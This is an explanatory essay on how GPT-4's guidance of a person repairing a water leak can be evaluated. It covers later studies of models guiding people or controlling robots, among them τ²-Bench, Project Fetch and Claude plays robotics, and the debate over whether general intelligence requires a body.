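In the water-leak demonstration, a person carried out GPT-4's instructions and could misunderstand, improve on or ignore them, unlike the software in the house game, which followed commands exactly.

Outsiders have written little about the exchange. Toloka's *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) on the brink of surpassing human intelligence?*, a company blog post, gives it as an example of a physical-world task and mentions only that GPT-4 helped a human repair a leak. The early GPT-4 worked only with text, so in this kind of help the person has to describe what they see, try the check or repair GPT-4 proposes, and report the result.

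### Who does the work

When helping someone find a leak, a good guide picks the check that will rule out the most causes, then takes the result into account. If someone finds water in the cupboard under the kitchen sink, for example, GPT-4 might suggest drying the pipes, running the tap and watching for the first drop. If no drop appears, the sink's own pipes are probably sound, and the next check might be whether the cupboard gets wet when the dishwasher empties.

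GPT-4 makes that choice, and the person does nearly everything else, including deciding which details to mention and feeling when a plastic nut is tight enough. GPT-4 can warn about an extension lead lying in the water only if the person mentions it, either unprompted or in answer to a question. The person also has to notice if the sink has no valve where GPT-4 said it would be.

Whether the repair succeeds depends on the person's skill as well as GPT-4's advice, so a success is evidence about the two together and only weak evidence about GPT-4 alone. A handy person could fix the leak despite mediocre advice, and even excellent advice might not stop a clumsy person from making it worse.

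Researchers could isolate GPT-4's contribution by setting up identical leaks and randomly giving people who know nothing about plumbing GPT-4, a search engine or a printed repair guide. They would then record how many people stopped the leak, how long it took and how often someone did something dangerous. The printed guide is the most informative comparison because it contains much of the same knowledge but can't respond to what the person finds. If people did equally well with the guide, the conversation added nothing. No outside account of the demonstration mentions such a comparison.

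### Live guidance and replays

Outside accounts don't establish whether the person was fixing the leak during the conversation with GPT-4 or whether the researchers relayed events from a leak that someone had already fixed.

In a replay, GPT-4's advice has no effect on what happens next. Suppose the owner originally replaced a washer, and GPT-4 suggests tightening a nut instead. Nobody tried that, so the researcher doesn't know whether it would have worked. The researcher can skip the suggestion and report what the owner did next, or make up a result. Either way, bad advice causes no damage, and the leak still ends up fixed.

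Researchers can still use a replay to check whether each reply makes sense given the latest report, and they can run the same record through several models. They could also count how often GPT-4 suggested what the owner did, but a different suggestion isn't necessarily worse. Bubeck described the same problem with scoring film reviews.

*The Dawn of LMMs* (2023) gives a clear example of a live exchange. Researchers showed GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, the living room from an online house tour and told it to get something from the fridge. GPT-4V guessed that the kitchen was towards the hallway and suggested turning right and moving forward. The researchers made that move in the tour and gave GPT-4V the new view. Although the pictures of the house already existed, the exchange was live because GPT-4V's choice determined which picture came next.

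### Later tests of guidance

Technical support resembles the leak problem because the agent has to guide the person holding the broken phone. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier τ-bench customer-service test to technical support. The agent can look up and change the customer's account, but only the customer, played by GPT-4.1, can change the settings on a simulated phone. If mobile data has stopped working, the agent may have to enable roaming on the account and talk the customer through turning off airplane mode. A program then checks whether the phone works, and the agent gets no credit if it doesn't.

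As the agent, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the 114 tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%. When the researchers let the agent operate the phone itself, GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points higher, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini was 25 points higher. These differences are the most direct estimate here of how much worse a model does when it has to act through someone else. They may be somewhat too large, because the agent working alone also received a ticket that summarised the problem and specified what would count as success.

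GPT-4.1 and o4-mini almost never succeeded when working with a customer on a fix that took more than seven actions. The advantage of working alone also shrank as the number of actions grew, so communication wasn't the only obstacle.

The agents tended to do better with a customer whose profile described a patient office administrator than with one described as a retired librarian who found technology overwhelming. They did no better with customers who had no profile than with the librarian, so it is hard to know what the profiles changed.

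These models date from early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The test is also easier than a real leak in one respect, because the simulated customer gets the phone's status from a program, already in words, while a person has to look at a wet pipe and describe it. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't explicitly model the gap between expert and novice. That gap could cause most of the difficulty when a guide writes "compression nut" to someone who has never seen one.

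In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees with little robotics experience had a day to make a real robot dog fetch a beach ball. Anthropic randomly chose four of them to work with its model Claude, while the other four had the internet and one another. This is close to the search-engine comparison that would have been useful for the leak.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half the time. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. Incorrect claims online led the other team to give up on the easiest method, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. But the team without Claude was faster at some steps, including writing a program to steer the robot.

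With only two teams, one unusually good programmer could account for much of the difference. Anthropic also points out that its staff use Claude every day, so suddenly losing it may have disoriented the other team.

The people working with Claude also made a mistake when they told their robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything. Claude had written most of the control program, but it presumably had no information about where the table was, just as GPT-4 would have had none about an extension lead under a sink.

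### Models that control robots themselves

Less than a year later, most of those tasks no longer needed a human team. In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt the programming tasks alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. Opus 4.7 took under ten minutes in total on the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with about three hours for the team with Claude.

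Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. People using a handheld controller had managed this by watching the ball roll off course and correcting their next move. Opus 4.7 got the robot behind the ball but knocked the ball about with little control. The volunteers' own attempt to program this step had failed too, although a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded.

A model's success at controlling a robot depends heavily on how much of the movement it has to produce. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave models a simulated arm and kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The best model completed 5.5% of the tasks when it chose each movement itself. The models did far better when they could accept or change movements proposed by a separate neural network trained to control robot arms. On familiar tasks, however, the network did even better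 without their supervision. On new tasks that the network couldn't do alone, the strongest models helped somewhat.

Speed was another obstacle. A person using a wrench keeps their balance without thinking, but keeping a legged robot upright in real time would take roughly 83 commands a second. The models managed less than one, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model produced its next command.

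The team also tested the models on a real robot dog. Grok 4.1 Fast, sent to find a table marked with a blue X, saw the table's reflection in a glass door and charged at the door until someone stopped the robot. No model could complete a loop of the office corridors using vision alone.

Berman and colleagues found that newer models generally did better, though not on every task. When choosing each movement of the simulated arm, Claude Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it. A simulated humanoid was the hardest robot to control, and no model got it to stand up from a collapsed position.

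### Does general intelligence need a body?

Some critics of the Sparks paper thought that good plumbing advice could not be evidence of general intelligence, because GPT-4 had no body and had never handled a pipe.

In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue that a sentence is only one interpretation of a situation and leaves most of it out. They give the example of someone asking whether they can eat a banana. The answer depends on whose banana it is, whether the person has allergies and whether the banana is made of wax. Even an explanation of ripeness ultimately rests on other people having eaten bananas of a similar colour. Similarly, if a person writes that water is coming from the pipe, their description already includes a guess about the source of the leak, and GPT-4 can't see the leak to check.

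Tan and Jaiswal respond to the objection that general intelligence means reasoning and planning, while using a wrench is a matter for robotics. They argue that one could exclude vision and language in the same way, and that a plan isn't feasible unless it allows for physical limits such as headroom and how much weight a floor can bear. This is a good reason to want a planner to know about such limits, but it doesn't show that the planner must have physically experienced them itself.

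Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023), in *Brain in a Vat*, compare language models to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's imaginary brain in a vat, which a computer supplies with a convincing illusion of the world. Putnam argued that the brain's words would not refer to real objects, however fluently it used them. Ma and colleagues think that a language model likewise connects words only to other words, and that people who see intelligence in its output are supplying the meaning themselves.

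As an illustration, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" describes two GPT-4 sessions talking to each other, starting from a remark about hot weather. The sessions were soon thanking each other over and over. This is weak evidence, since two people with nothing to discuss and no way to leave might do much the same. It also has little bearing on the leak, where the person kept adding new information.

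Ma and colleagues also argue that people understand the world through repeated trial and error, not simply by reading manuals. But they concede that some of this knowledge comes from other people's experience, which is a large concession because online plumbing advice consists almost entirely of such experience.

Bubeck, by contrast, saw no problem with a general intelligence that existed only in the digital world. He raised the objection about embodiment himself when Microsoft Research asked him about AGI, but gave no argument for his view. In the same conversation, though, he said that current systems were fundamentally limited in discovering new facts because they couldn't run experiments as a baby does when it plays with a ball, and he proposed connecting them to a simulator. So Bubeck and his critics agree that a system learns something by acting and seeing what happens, but disagree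 about whether it needs a physical body to do so.

The leak example can't settle that disagreement because a person did the physical work for GPT-4, such as finding the valve it mentioned. A better test would compare GPT-4 with an experienced plumber who could help beginners only by text chat from another room. Neither could see or touch the pipes, but the plumber would have years of hands-on practice. If beginners did much better with the plumber, that would be some evidence that experience provides something reading doesn't, although the plumber's practice at questioning customers could also explain the difference.

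An experiment by Berman and colleagues bears more directly on Tan and Jaiswal's claim about language. In robot tasks, they replaced the models' images with detailed descriptions written by another model. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, apparently because they were poor at reading spatial details from images. As Tan and Jaiswal would expect, the descriptions left out something that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could use, but these newer models did only slightly worse without the images.

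Tan and Jaiswal also believe most discerning researchers won't accept that a system has AGI until it has successfully controlled a robot in live, uncontrolled conditions for an extended period. The leak example and the robot tests above fall far short of that standard. But Tan and Jaiswal are predicting what would convince researchers, and a system could be intelligent without convincing them.

Robots may need less elaborate bodies than people assumed. A designer of robot challenges, interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, had expected robots to need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only vision. But they learned from demonstrations in which a person operated the robot remotely, which is closer to Ma and colleagues' idea of learning by acting than to reading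 a manual.
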